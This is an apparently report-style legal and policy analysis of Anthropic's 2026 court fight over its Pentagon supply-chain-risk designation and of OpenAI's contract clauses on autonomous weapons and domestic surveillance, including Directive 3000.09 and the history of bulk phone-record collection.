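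Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with limits tied to law and department policy.

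Anthropic received a formal letter on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The measures affected far more than the agreement, which was worth up to $200 million. The Treasury and other civilian agencies stopped using Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work that used it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. However, Anthropic produced the estimate for its lawsuit, and court orders soon suspended many of the measures.

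Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that one designation rested on section 3252 of the military code and the other on section 4713 of the public contracts code. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 comes from a 2018 procurement security law with a broader definition. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review designations under section 4713.

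Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders on March 26. The administration then removed the labels and took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, so defense contractors still could not use Claude on defense contracts. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court management of military AI purchases during a war, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

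### Two courts on the reason for the exclusion

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and exceeded its authority under section 3252. On motive, she relied mainly on the government's own language. Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The prohibitions had been in place for two years, during which the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance.

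Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that her final order preserved the department's ability to switch suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. In the passages quoted by Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function. The law's definition of that risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old ones. Hegseth's January memorandum supports the last point, because it called for the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

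Katsas accepted that Anthropic's AI safety advocacy was protected speech, but he found that the department had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". On this reading, a company can receive a national security designation simply for refusing to sell its product for every lawful use.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion. In her view, Congress did not intend to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

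The two rulings can both be right about their statutes, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin relied on a filing in which the government said it feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. If so, Anthropic could not have removed the danger by signing, and its refusal to sign is a less convincing reason for the exclusion. The majority's best answer is that the refusal showed how far Anthropic would go to impose its own limits. But Anthropic had stated those limits openly, which a company planning secret changes would have had little reason to do.

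The appeals ruling also affects other suppliers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

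On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also objected that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations get. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch.

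### What a fixed prohibition secures

Because the department had to ask Anthropic to change its prohibitions, Anthropic could refuse and explain why in public. If the limits had depended on department policy, officials could have rewritten the policy without telling Anthropic, and the public might never have heard about the change.

| What the department does | Limit tied to its current policy | Fixed prohibition |
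|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its policy | The limit lapses | The limit stays |
| Asks the developer to lift the limit | It has no need to | The developer can refuse |
| Uses the model in breach of the limit | The developer may never find out | The developer may never find out |
| Changes supplier | The limit no longer matters | The limit no longer matters |

The earlier cost model, in which the forbidden use was worth 100 and a breach carried a 30 percent chance of losing 500, can also include switching suppliers. If switching costs 60, the department gains 40 by doing so. The fixed prohibition then prevents the department from using one company's model for the forbidden purpose, but the department can still pursue that purpose with another supplier's model.

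The 30 percent chance of detection was also high for a developer that cannot see how its customer uses the model. At 1 percent, the expected penalty falls to 5, and a secret breach brings a net gain of 95. A department willing to break the contract had little reason to fight over its wording. The department did fight, which suggests that its officials expected to obey the limit or objected in principle to a supplier setting one.

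How hard it is for the department to replace Anthropic depends on what other developers will sell. If every capable supplier kept the same two prohibitions, the department could not escape them by changing suppliers. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised the same concerns.

Penalties for refusal make such a common position less likely. In an ordinary negotiation, a developer that insists on a limit risks losing the contract. Anthropic estimates that its refusal could cost it at least ten times the value of the contract. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, other developers will have to allow for a similar loss before they insist on a fixed prohibition. If the full court reverses it and Lin's ruling survives any appeal, the government could still take its business elsewhere, but it would find it much harder to use these laws to punish a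 company for refusing.

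## OpenAI's autonomous weapons clause and Pentagon Directive 3000.09

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. The company listed three red lines, or uses it says it will not allow in any circumstances. One is using its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, and OpenAI said Anthropic had the same red line.

The contract language OpenAI published the next day is narrower. It rules out that use only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so what it prohibits depends on those rules. The main one is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapon systems. About three months after the deal, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

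### What each phrase forbids

The published passage opens by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", a slight rewording of the "any lawful use" term. This adds no new restriction, because unlawful purposes were already prohibited before anyone signed.

Use must also be "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". "Applicable law" repeats the word "lawful". Operational requirements are whatever the department needs for its operations, so they can hardly prevent a use that the department wants, and a commander could cite them to justify it. The reference to protocols may add a little, because "well-established" implies practices with some history, and a new protocol written to permit a disputed use might not qualify. But the published language names no protocols, and Howard and Versweyveld argue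 that none currently exist and that the military could set its own.

Under the clause, the system may not "independently direct" an autonomous weapon if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because of that condition, the clause covers only conduct that some other rule already restricts, whereas Anthropic's prohibition is fixed. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog who consulted an expert in national security law, reports that general statutes govern the use of armed force but that, to the writers' knowledge, only department policy deals specifically with autonomous weapons. If so, department policy determines most of what the clause forbids.

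The word "independently" narrows the prohibition further, because a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not directing a weapon independently. The military's current use of language models is also closer to ranking targets than to directing weapons. The June 2026 NOTUS news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes models such as Claude and ChatGPT as helping troops identify likely targets in conflicts like the Iran war.

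The same sentence keeps the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities". Howard and Versweyveld connect those authorities to the "lawful purposes" at the start of the passage, but the phrase more naturally refers to the law, regulation and department policy listed just before it. On either reading, the requirement for human approval has to come from outside the contract.

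The passage ends by requiring the department to rigorously verify, validate and test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. That sentence begins "Per DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)", and the directive already imposed this requirement.

Under the clause, if an officer used the model in a way that broke department policy, the department would also be in breach of its contract with OpenAI, which OpenAI has said it could then terminate. Without the clause, OpenAI would have to rely on the department to enforce its own rules. The clause doesn't help OpenAI if the department changes the policy.

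### What the directive requires

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who picks the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

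The directive's main rule is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The Astral Codex Ten post quotes the US government's explanation that this is "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A commander who chooses the area and time of an attack but lets the weapon find its own targets may therefore have exercised enough judgment. As the post points out, the institution that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate.

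Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review, unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before the military fields it, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, that testing included realistic enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

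Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the directive's senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles, if they fire at equipment, not people. The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities or mines. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

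People outside the government know little about how the review works in practice and cannot say whether officials have ever rejected a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, Breaking Defense reported in 2023. When a reporter asked again after the 2023 revision, the department declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

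### Whether any weapon must stay under human control

The directive does not require any class of weapon to stay permanently under human control. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explained that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that appeared nowhere in department policy. The 2023 revision did not add such a requirement, and the phrase "human control" does not occur in its rules or definitions. The omission is probably deliberate, since the United States objects to the word "control" in international talks on these weapons, according to Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

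A defense official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous systems. The directive contains no such statement. The official may have been describing the department's practice, which is easier to change than a written policy.

The closest thing to a requirement of human control is a restriction on combatant commanders, the officers who run US operations in each region or field. They need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exemptions or to modify it to operate outside them.

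Suppose a person remotely flies an armed military drone and chooses each target, and a commander wants OpenAI's model to choose the targets instead. That change would make the drone an autonomous weapon. If the drone attacks people, none of the exemptions applies, so a person must keep choosing the targets until the senior officials approve the change. Department policy can fairly be said to require human control in this case, and on that reading OpenAI's clause would forbid the commander from using the model this way.

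If the commander's service submits the modified drone for review, tests it and obtains both approvals, department policy no longer requires a person to choose the targets. The clause then no longer prevents the drone from choosing them, even though nobody has amended the directive or the contract. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary could waive the review.

The clause therefore affects who must authorize an autonomous use but does not permanently rule out any such use. Even so, the approval requirement can matter. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons that could act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous weapons only because of policy. No technical barrier keeps a person in charge of them, so required approval may be the only safeguard.

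The directive requires "judgment" in the design of a weapon and "approval" for its use, and a department lawyer could also argue that neither is "control". On that narrower reading, the clause might forbid nothing under the directive. A court would probably resist this, because judges prefer to give every part of a contract some effect. The lawyer might do better by arguing that supervision counts as control. The model could then select every target as long as a person watched and could press a stop button.

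### How the directive changed between 2012 and 2023

Deputy secretaries of defense approved both main versions of Directive 3000.09, Ashton Carter in 2012 and Kathleen Hicks in 2023, and neither version needed a vote in Congress. The department can still revise the directive's review process alone, but a bill described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) would put that process into statute.

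The department presented the 2023 revision as modest. In the department's news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core of the directive remained unchanged. Critics and trade reporters largely agreed. Human Rights Watch (2023), which thought the policy inadequate, found that the revision did not radically change it. Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits.

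A comparison with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) shows changes in both directions.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not select new targets by themselves | No specific rule |
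| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Defend staffed bases and crewed platforms; may not select people as targets | Also defend uncrewed vehicles; may select only equipment as targets |
| Substantially changed versions of an approved weapon | No express rule on a new senior review | Need a new senior review |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |

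The rule on lost communications came closest to what most people would mean by human control. It prohibited designs that let a drone start choosing its own targets if it lost its link to its operator. Removing the rule may have changed less than it seems, because a weapon designed to do this has an autonomous mode, which generally triggers the senior review under the 2023 version. But officials can now approve a design that the rule used to prohibit.

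The revised Directive 3000.09 also replaces references to "loss of control" of a weapon to unauthorized parties with references to those parties interfering with its operation. This edit may not change how anyone builds a weapon, but it could affect a contract that depends on whether department policy "requires human control", since the answer depends partly on the policy's wording. An official editing the directive for some other purpose could change what OpenAI's clause covers without having thought about OpenAI.

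### The order to update the directive

President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. Section 3(a) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The stated reason for the yearly review was the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

The memorandum does not specify what the update should change. The update must be consistent with a general policy that includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official could easily count the senior review as such a barrier. But the same policy calls for AI that is reliable, controllable and operated within the law and government policy, which could justify stricter testing. The president also rescinded the previous national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, and told agencies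 to bring all their relevant policies into line with the new one. "Department policy" in OpenAI's clause covers the Pentagon's other policies too, so changes to those could also affect the clause.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* observes that the directive is now on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A yearly review need not lead to a yearly rewrite, but it lowers *c*, the cost of changing the standard in the earlier model. An official who wants to loosen a rule no longer has to persuade the department to reopen the directive, because the review reopens it anyway.

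OpenAI would also take a risk if it resisted a change to the directive. Section 3(b) of the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. Insisting on an older version of the directive might not count as a pattern of such conduct, but the department would be the first to decide.

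Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace of the revision in a letter to Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) credited the existing directive with procedures that keep weapons within geographic limits, let operators stop them and make them harder for an enemy to manipulate. He warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by restricting US bases and flights. He suggested that adversaries might even try to cause such incidents.

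Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's previous revision of the directive, was less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had written the text to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in the same report that a policy on this technology could be out of date in six months. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to revise the directive often, and for a supplier that firmly objects to autonomous weapons to write its objection into the contract itself.

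No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Tan wrote on July 24 that the update was still pending. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that a new command for autonomous warfare should begin operating by October 2027, but mentioned no new directive. The department may have issued an update without publicizing it, but delay seems more likely because it released both earlier versions to the public. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest one known, and any changes made since then are unknown.

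### The claim that the contract froze the rules

OpenAI addressed what would happen if the government changed the law or department policy in the questions and answers it published with the clause. It said that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of its systems must still meet current standards even if the rules change. In this report's terms, OpenAI was claiming that the contract makes a dated reference.

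An X user then asked Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the department read "applicable law" as the law at signing or the law at the time of use. Howard and Versweyveld reproduce her reply that "we intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing. It is unclear whether "we" included the department, whose reading the user had asked about. A court would give OpenAI's intention much more weight if the department had shared it, or had known of it when it signed.

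Howard and Versweyveld's best reply is that the prohibition applies where "Department policy requires human control", with no date attached. The date appears only in the next sentence, which is about testing. The drafters could have frozen the requirement of human control by writing "where Department policy as of 25 January 2023 requires human control".

Chief Justice Roberts's rule of thumb for statutes supports the same reading, since "Department policy" is a general subject and the January 2023 directive is a particular text. Contracts are not statutes, but the distinction fits the ordinary meaning of the words here. Under it, the prohibition changes whenever Department policy does, and OpenAI has a reasonable argument that the testing sentence refers to the directive as it stood in January 2023.

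Howard and Versweyveld reject even that. They read the testing sentence as a statement of fact about the current directive, which creates no obligation for either side. This reading goes a little too far, because the wording is that uses of AI "must undergo" testing, and parties to a contract usually write "must" to create a duty. In the dispute over NASA's satellite contract, the dated policy prevailed over a general reference to government policy. OpenAI's lawyers could argue on the same ground that the January 2023 testing rules still apply after an update.

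The department could answer that OpenAI's sentence begins with "Per", which may only identify where an existing duty comes from, whereas NASA had promised to schedule launches "in accordance with" the dated policy. It could also answer that the date may only identify the document. The Astral Codex Ten post adds that the contract permits "all lawful purposes" without a date, so a testing rule fixed at the directive's date could come to contradict that permission. Under the satellite precedent, the specific term should prevail, but the question is close enough that a developer would not want to depend on this argument. The argument also covers only testing, and nothing in the published language supports a similar one for human control.

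The changes the parties made a few days later do not settle whether the weapons rules are frozen. By March 2, after OpenAI had published its view that they were, the parties had added language on surveillance. If the department read OpenAI's explanation and agreed to the new terms without objecting, a court might treat its silence as some evidence of a shared understanding. But the parties could also have added a sentence specifying the date of the weapons rules that apply, and the additions OpenAI published contain no such sentence. The full contract may contain one, though OpenAI would have had every reason to publish it, since it would have answered the criticism directly.

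### What other lawyers thought

Howard and Versweyveld quote three lawyers who also thought the clause did little to restrict the department. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the only real restriction was that the department had to obey the law and its own policy, which it could change. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department attorney, was still working out the terms but increasingly believed that they "were not substantive restrictions on what DoD could do". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, endorsed a comment by Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who had called the words after the "all lawful use" permission "window dressing".

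They were all judging a short excerpt from a contract, and Carson also gave feedback on a draft of the article, so his agreement with it is not fully independent. A properly dated clause would have answered Bullock's objection, which depends on the reference being floating, but not Rozenshtein and Carson's doubt that the clause restricted much to begin with.

If senior officials have not approved a use, the clause gives OpenAI a right to terminate that it would otherwise lack, so calling it "window dressing" is too harsh. That description is close to the truth for uses they have approved.

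### Whether the government could have agreed to a freeze

Howard and Versweyveld also argue that the government cannot bind itself in this way, so even an explicit freeze might fail. Besides *Winstar* and *Mottley*, they cite two nineteenth-century cases about companies whose charters allowed a business that the state later restricted. Mississippi granted a lottery charter in 1867 and prohibited lotteries in 1868. In 1879 the Supreme Court held that the charter did not protect the company, because a state cannot bargain away its power to regulate for the public welfare. A Massachusetts brewing company with a charter to make malt liquor had lost a similar case in 1877.

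This objection is much weaker than the one about wording. The lottery, the brewer and the Mottleys relied on old promises to defend something the law had since forbidden, while a frozen weapons clause would only keep the department from using OpenAI's model for something newly allowed. Similarly, a lease can prohibit dogs in a city where anyone may own one, and the city council remains free to change its dog laws.

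Howard and Versweyveld reply, in effect, that a department with a frozen contract would be unlikely to support new laws that contradict it, which would create a freeze in practice. But a department's lobbying does not reduce Congress's power. A department that wanted more freedom could also renegotiate the contract or use another company's model, either of which would be easier than opposing legislation.

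Anthropic's two prohibitions are the best evidence against the objection that such terms have no force against the government. Both applied to lawful as well as unlawful uses, and the department used Claude under them before the dispute began. The department later asked Anthropic to remove them and punished the company for refusing. It would have had little need to do either if the terms had no force. The thrift and satellite cases only partly settle what a court would order after a breach.

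The cases do help Howard and Versweyveld on how to interpret the contract. They quote Justice Scalia's view that governments do not ordinarily agree to curtail their powers and that courts should read contracts with that in mind. A judge who shared that view would want clearer language than a date in a neighboring sentence before finding that the department had given up the benefit of its own policy changes.

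### What a frozen directive would secure

Even if OpenAI won the argument about dates, it would have preserved the January 2023 directive, which allows the department to approve autonomous weapons. The table compares the two readings of the clause. It assumes that OpenAI's reading covers the whole directive and that an unapproved autonomous use counts as one where policy requires human control.

| What happens | If the clause follows current policy | If the clause keeps the 2023 policy |
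|---|---|---|
| An update removes the senior review | The department can use the model without that review | The department still needs the 2023 approvals |
| An update weakens testing | The weaker tests are enough | The department must still meet the 2023 tests |
| An update requires a person to approve every strike | The model may not replace that person | The clause adds no such limit, though the department's own policy does |
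| Senior officials approve an autonomous weapon under the 2023 rules | The department may proceed | The department may proceed |
| The deputy secretary waives the review in an urgent case | The department may proceed | The department may proceed |

OpenAI's reading would help the company if an update to the directive removed the senior review or weakened the tests. It could leave the company worse off if the update were stricter, although OpenAI probably meant the 2023 rules as a minimum. The two readings give the same result for a weapon that has already passed review or has a waiver.

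OpenAI also asked whether the deal would let the department use its models to power autonomous weapons, and answered its own question with a flat "No". Its reasons included the contract language and existing policy, but neither rules out a weapon that the department has approved. For those weapons, the answer depends on OpenAI's other reasons, mainly that it provides the models only through the cloud and runs its own safety stack (the classifiers and other safeguards around the models).

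## OpenAI's surveillance clause and the government's reading of surveillance law

OpenAI's contract limits surveillance much as it limits weapons, by referring to rules outside the contract. But most of the surveillance rules are in the Constitution and in statutes, which the Pentagon cannot rewrite. The Pentagon's lawyers can still decide how to interpret them, and a court may not review that interpretation for years, if ever.

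OpenAI published the first version of the limit on February 28, 2026, and added stronger language on March 2 after criticism from the public and some of its own researchers.

### The wording of February 28

For "intelligence activities", the original passage requires any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Executive Order 12333 and department directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". It rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". U.S. persons are, broadly, citizens and permanent residents. The passage also rules out domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

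The department already had to obey all of these authorities, so only the ban on unconstrained monitoring could forbid anything new, and it probably doesn't. Monitoring that has a stated purpose or a supervisor's approval is under some constraint, and the digital-rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" means "and according to whom". The awkward phrase "as consistent with these authorities" most likely means that monitoring is acceptable if it follows the listed rules, in which case the clause forbids only illegal monitoring.

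OpenAI's red line was broader than its surveillance clause because it ruled out mass domestic surveillance without mentioning the law. The company treated the two as equivalent because, it said, the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) concluded that the department does not consider all such surveillance illegal, because it refused to accept the same limit from Anthropic. Officials who thought the law already forbade all of it would have given up nothing by agreeing. The inference is not conclusive, since the department also objected on principle to a supplier setting limits.

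### Who can change the authorities

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant. Under FISA, the government generally needs an order from a special court that meets in secret before it wiretaps someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. The National Security Act mainly organizes the intelligence agencies and sets out their duties to Congress. *Executive Order 12333* (1981) governs much of the intelligence work that FISA leaves out, including most spying abroad. Department directives turn the order into procedures for military personnel.

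The table ranks them from hardest to easiest for the executive to change.

| Authority | Who can change the text | How officials can change its effect without Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states | A new legal opinion, until a court rejects it |
| FISA and the National Security Act | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | A new legal opinion, or a secret FISA court ruling that accepts the government's argument |
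| Executive Order 12333 | The president | A new order, or a decision to depart from the old one |
| Department directives | The secretary of defense, with the attorney general's approval for rules on Americans' information | A new directive |

President George W. Bush amended the executive order in 2003, 2004 and 2008. A president may not need to publish an amendment. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed that Justice Department lawyers believed a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it. A contract that refers to the order could therefore lose its effect without anyone outside the government knowing.

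### What the authorities leave open

The law bars the government from deliberately wiretapping Americans in bulk, but lets it keep much of what it collects about them while looking for someone else. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an agency that taps an undersea cable to find al-Qaeda messages and also gets the messages of millions of Americans. Intelligence lawyers call this incidental collection, although the agency knows in advance that it will happen. The agency can store the Americans' messages and later search them for a particular American.

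Ordinary words also have special meanings in this field. The Intercept (2014) published part of a legal handbook in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told its analysts to "adjust your vocabulary" before reading the rules on Americans' information. Under those rules, "collection" happened only when an officer officially accepted information for use, so an agency could hold records that it had not yet "collected". The Department of Defense (2016) later changed the definition so that collection happens "upon receipt", and its protections now apply as soon as information arrives. That change favored Americans, and a contract clause that follows department directives as they are amended would have included it, but a later secretary of defense and attorney general could reverse the change.

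The meaning of "surveillance" matters more for an AI contract because analysts would use a language model mostly to search communications the government already holds. As Laperruque explains, the government has long maintained that the word covers acquiring communications but not searching them afterward, even when an official searches for an American by name. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt argued that OpenAI had adopted the intelligence agencies' definitions by citing Executive Order 12333.

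The remaining gap is the one Amodei described, in which brokers collect Americans' data from phone apps and websites and the government buys it. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says that no current law restricts analyzing this data in bulk with AI. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But the DIA bought Americans' location data without warrants, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice. Laperruque writes that the executive branch has never published its reasoning and that no independent court has ruled on it.

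### How a legal opinion made bulk phone records "lawful"

On October 4, 2001, Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, issued the supporting legal opinion almost a month later, on November 2. In it, John Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's constitutional power to conduct searches for national security.

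Very few officials could read the opinion. In March 2004, new leaders at the Justice Department concluded that part of the wider surveillance program had no adequate legal basis, and several prepared to resign. According to Astral Codex Ten, even officials who did not know what the program was threatened to resign, assuming it must be very bad. Bush altered the program, but the NSA kept collecting phone records.

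On May 24, 2006, the FISA court approved the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records "relevant to" an authorized investigation. The government argued that everyone's phone records were relevant because investigators needed the whole set to find the few that mattered, an interpretation few readers would have guessed from the statute. Nobody appeared in court to argue the other side, and the court did not explain this interpretation in a written opinion until August 2013.

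At a Senate hearing on March 12, 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly." In June, newspapers published the phone-records order, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. On May 7, 2015, the federal appeals court in New York held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorized the bulk collection of phone records. The USA FREEDOM Act became law on June 2, and the collection ended on November 29, 14 years after it began.

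If OpenAI's February clause had covered a model that searched these records in 2003, the officials in charge would have relied on Yoo's opinion to find the search lawful. By 2007 they would also have had a court order. OpenAI probably could not have read either document. Freezing the law at the date of signing, as OpenAI says its contract does, would not have helped, because Yoo reinterpreted FISA's existing text. OpenAI would have learned from the 2015 ruling that the searches after 2006 had broken the contract, long after it could have prevented them.

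Congress has since made a repeat harder through the USA FREEDOM Act, which lets outside lawyers argue against the government in important FISA court cases and requires the government to review significant rulings for release. But these reforms do not apply to the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions, and agencies that buy data do not ask the FISA court first.

### What the amendment of March 2 added

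The main sentence of the added language provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", including the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA, no one may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. A second sentence, included "for the avoidance of doubt", states that the department understands this limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

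Several changes strengthen the limit. It no longer applies only to intelligence activities, and it drops the word "unconstrained". It names only authorities that the executive cannot rewrite alone, though the word "including" means that others could also apply. It also covers surveillance of a single American, whereas OpenAI's red line mentions only mass surveillance.

Tillipman notes that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could either condition the ban on domestic surveillance or simply reinforce it. If it conditions the ban, the department promises to refrain from domestic surveillance only as far as the law requires, and the ban adds nothing. She thinks the structure of the published terms supports this reading, with the government deciding what the law requires.

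The strongest argument that the contract forbids something the law allows is its sentence about bought data. The government considers buying such data lawful, so a ban on using it for tracking would be pointless if the contract forbade only what is already illegal. In the NASA satellite case, the judges refused to read a dated policy in a way that made it pointless, and a court could apply the same reasoning here.

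OpenAI has weakened this reply itself. When an X user asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyze commercial data at scale, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan answered that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) contrasts her answer with a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes purchases of such data by the government, including the Pentagon. If both parties believed that the law already forbade such analysis, the contract's sentence might only restate the law, and the Pentagon could say that it never agreed to anything more.

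The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" raise the problem of incidental collection. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or has a procedure for handling them. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command buying location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of them were Americans, the military acquired the movements of 980,000 Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any. But an analyst who then searches the data for a named American is acting deliberately, however the data arrived, so the qualifier excuses acquiring data much more easily than searching it.

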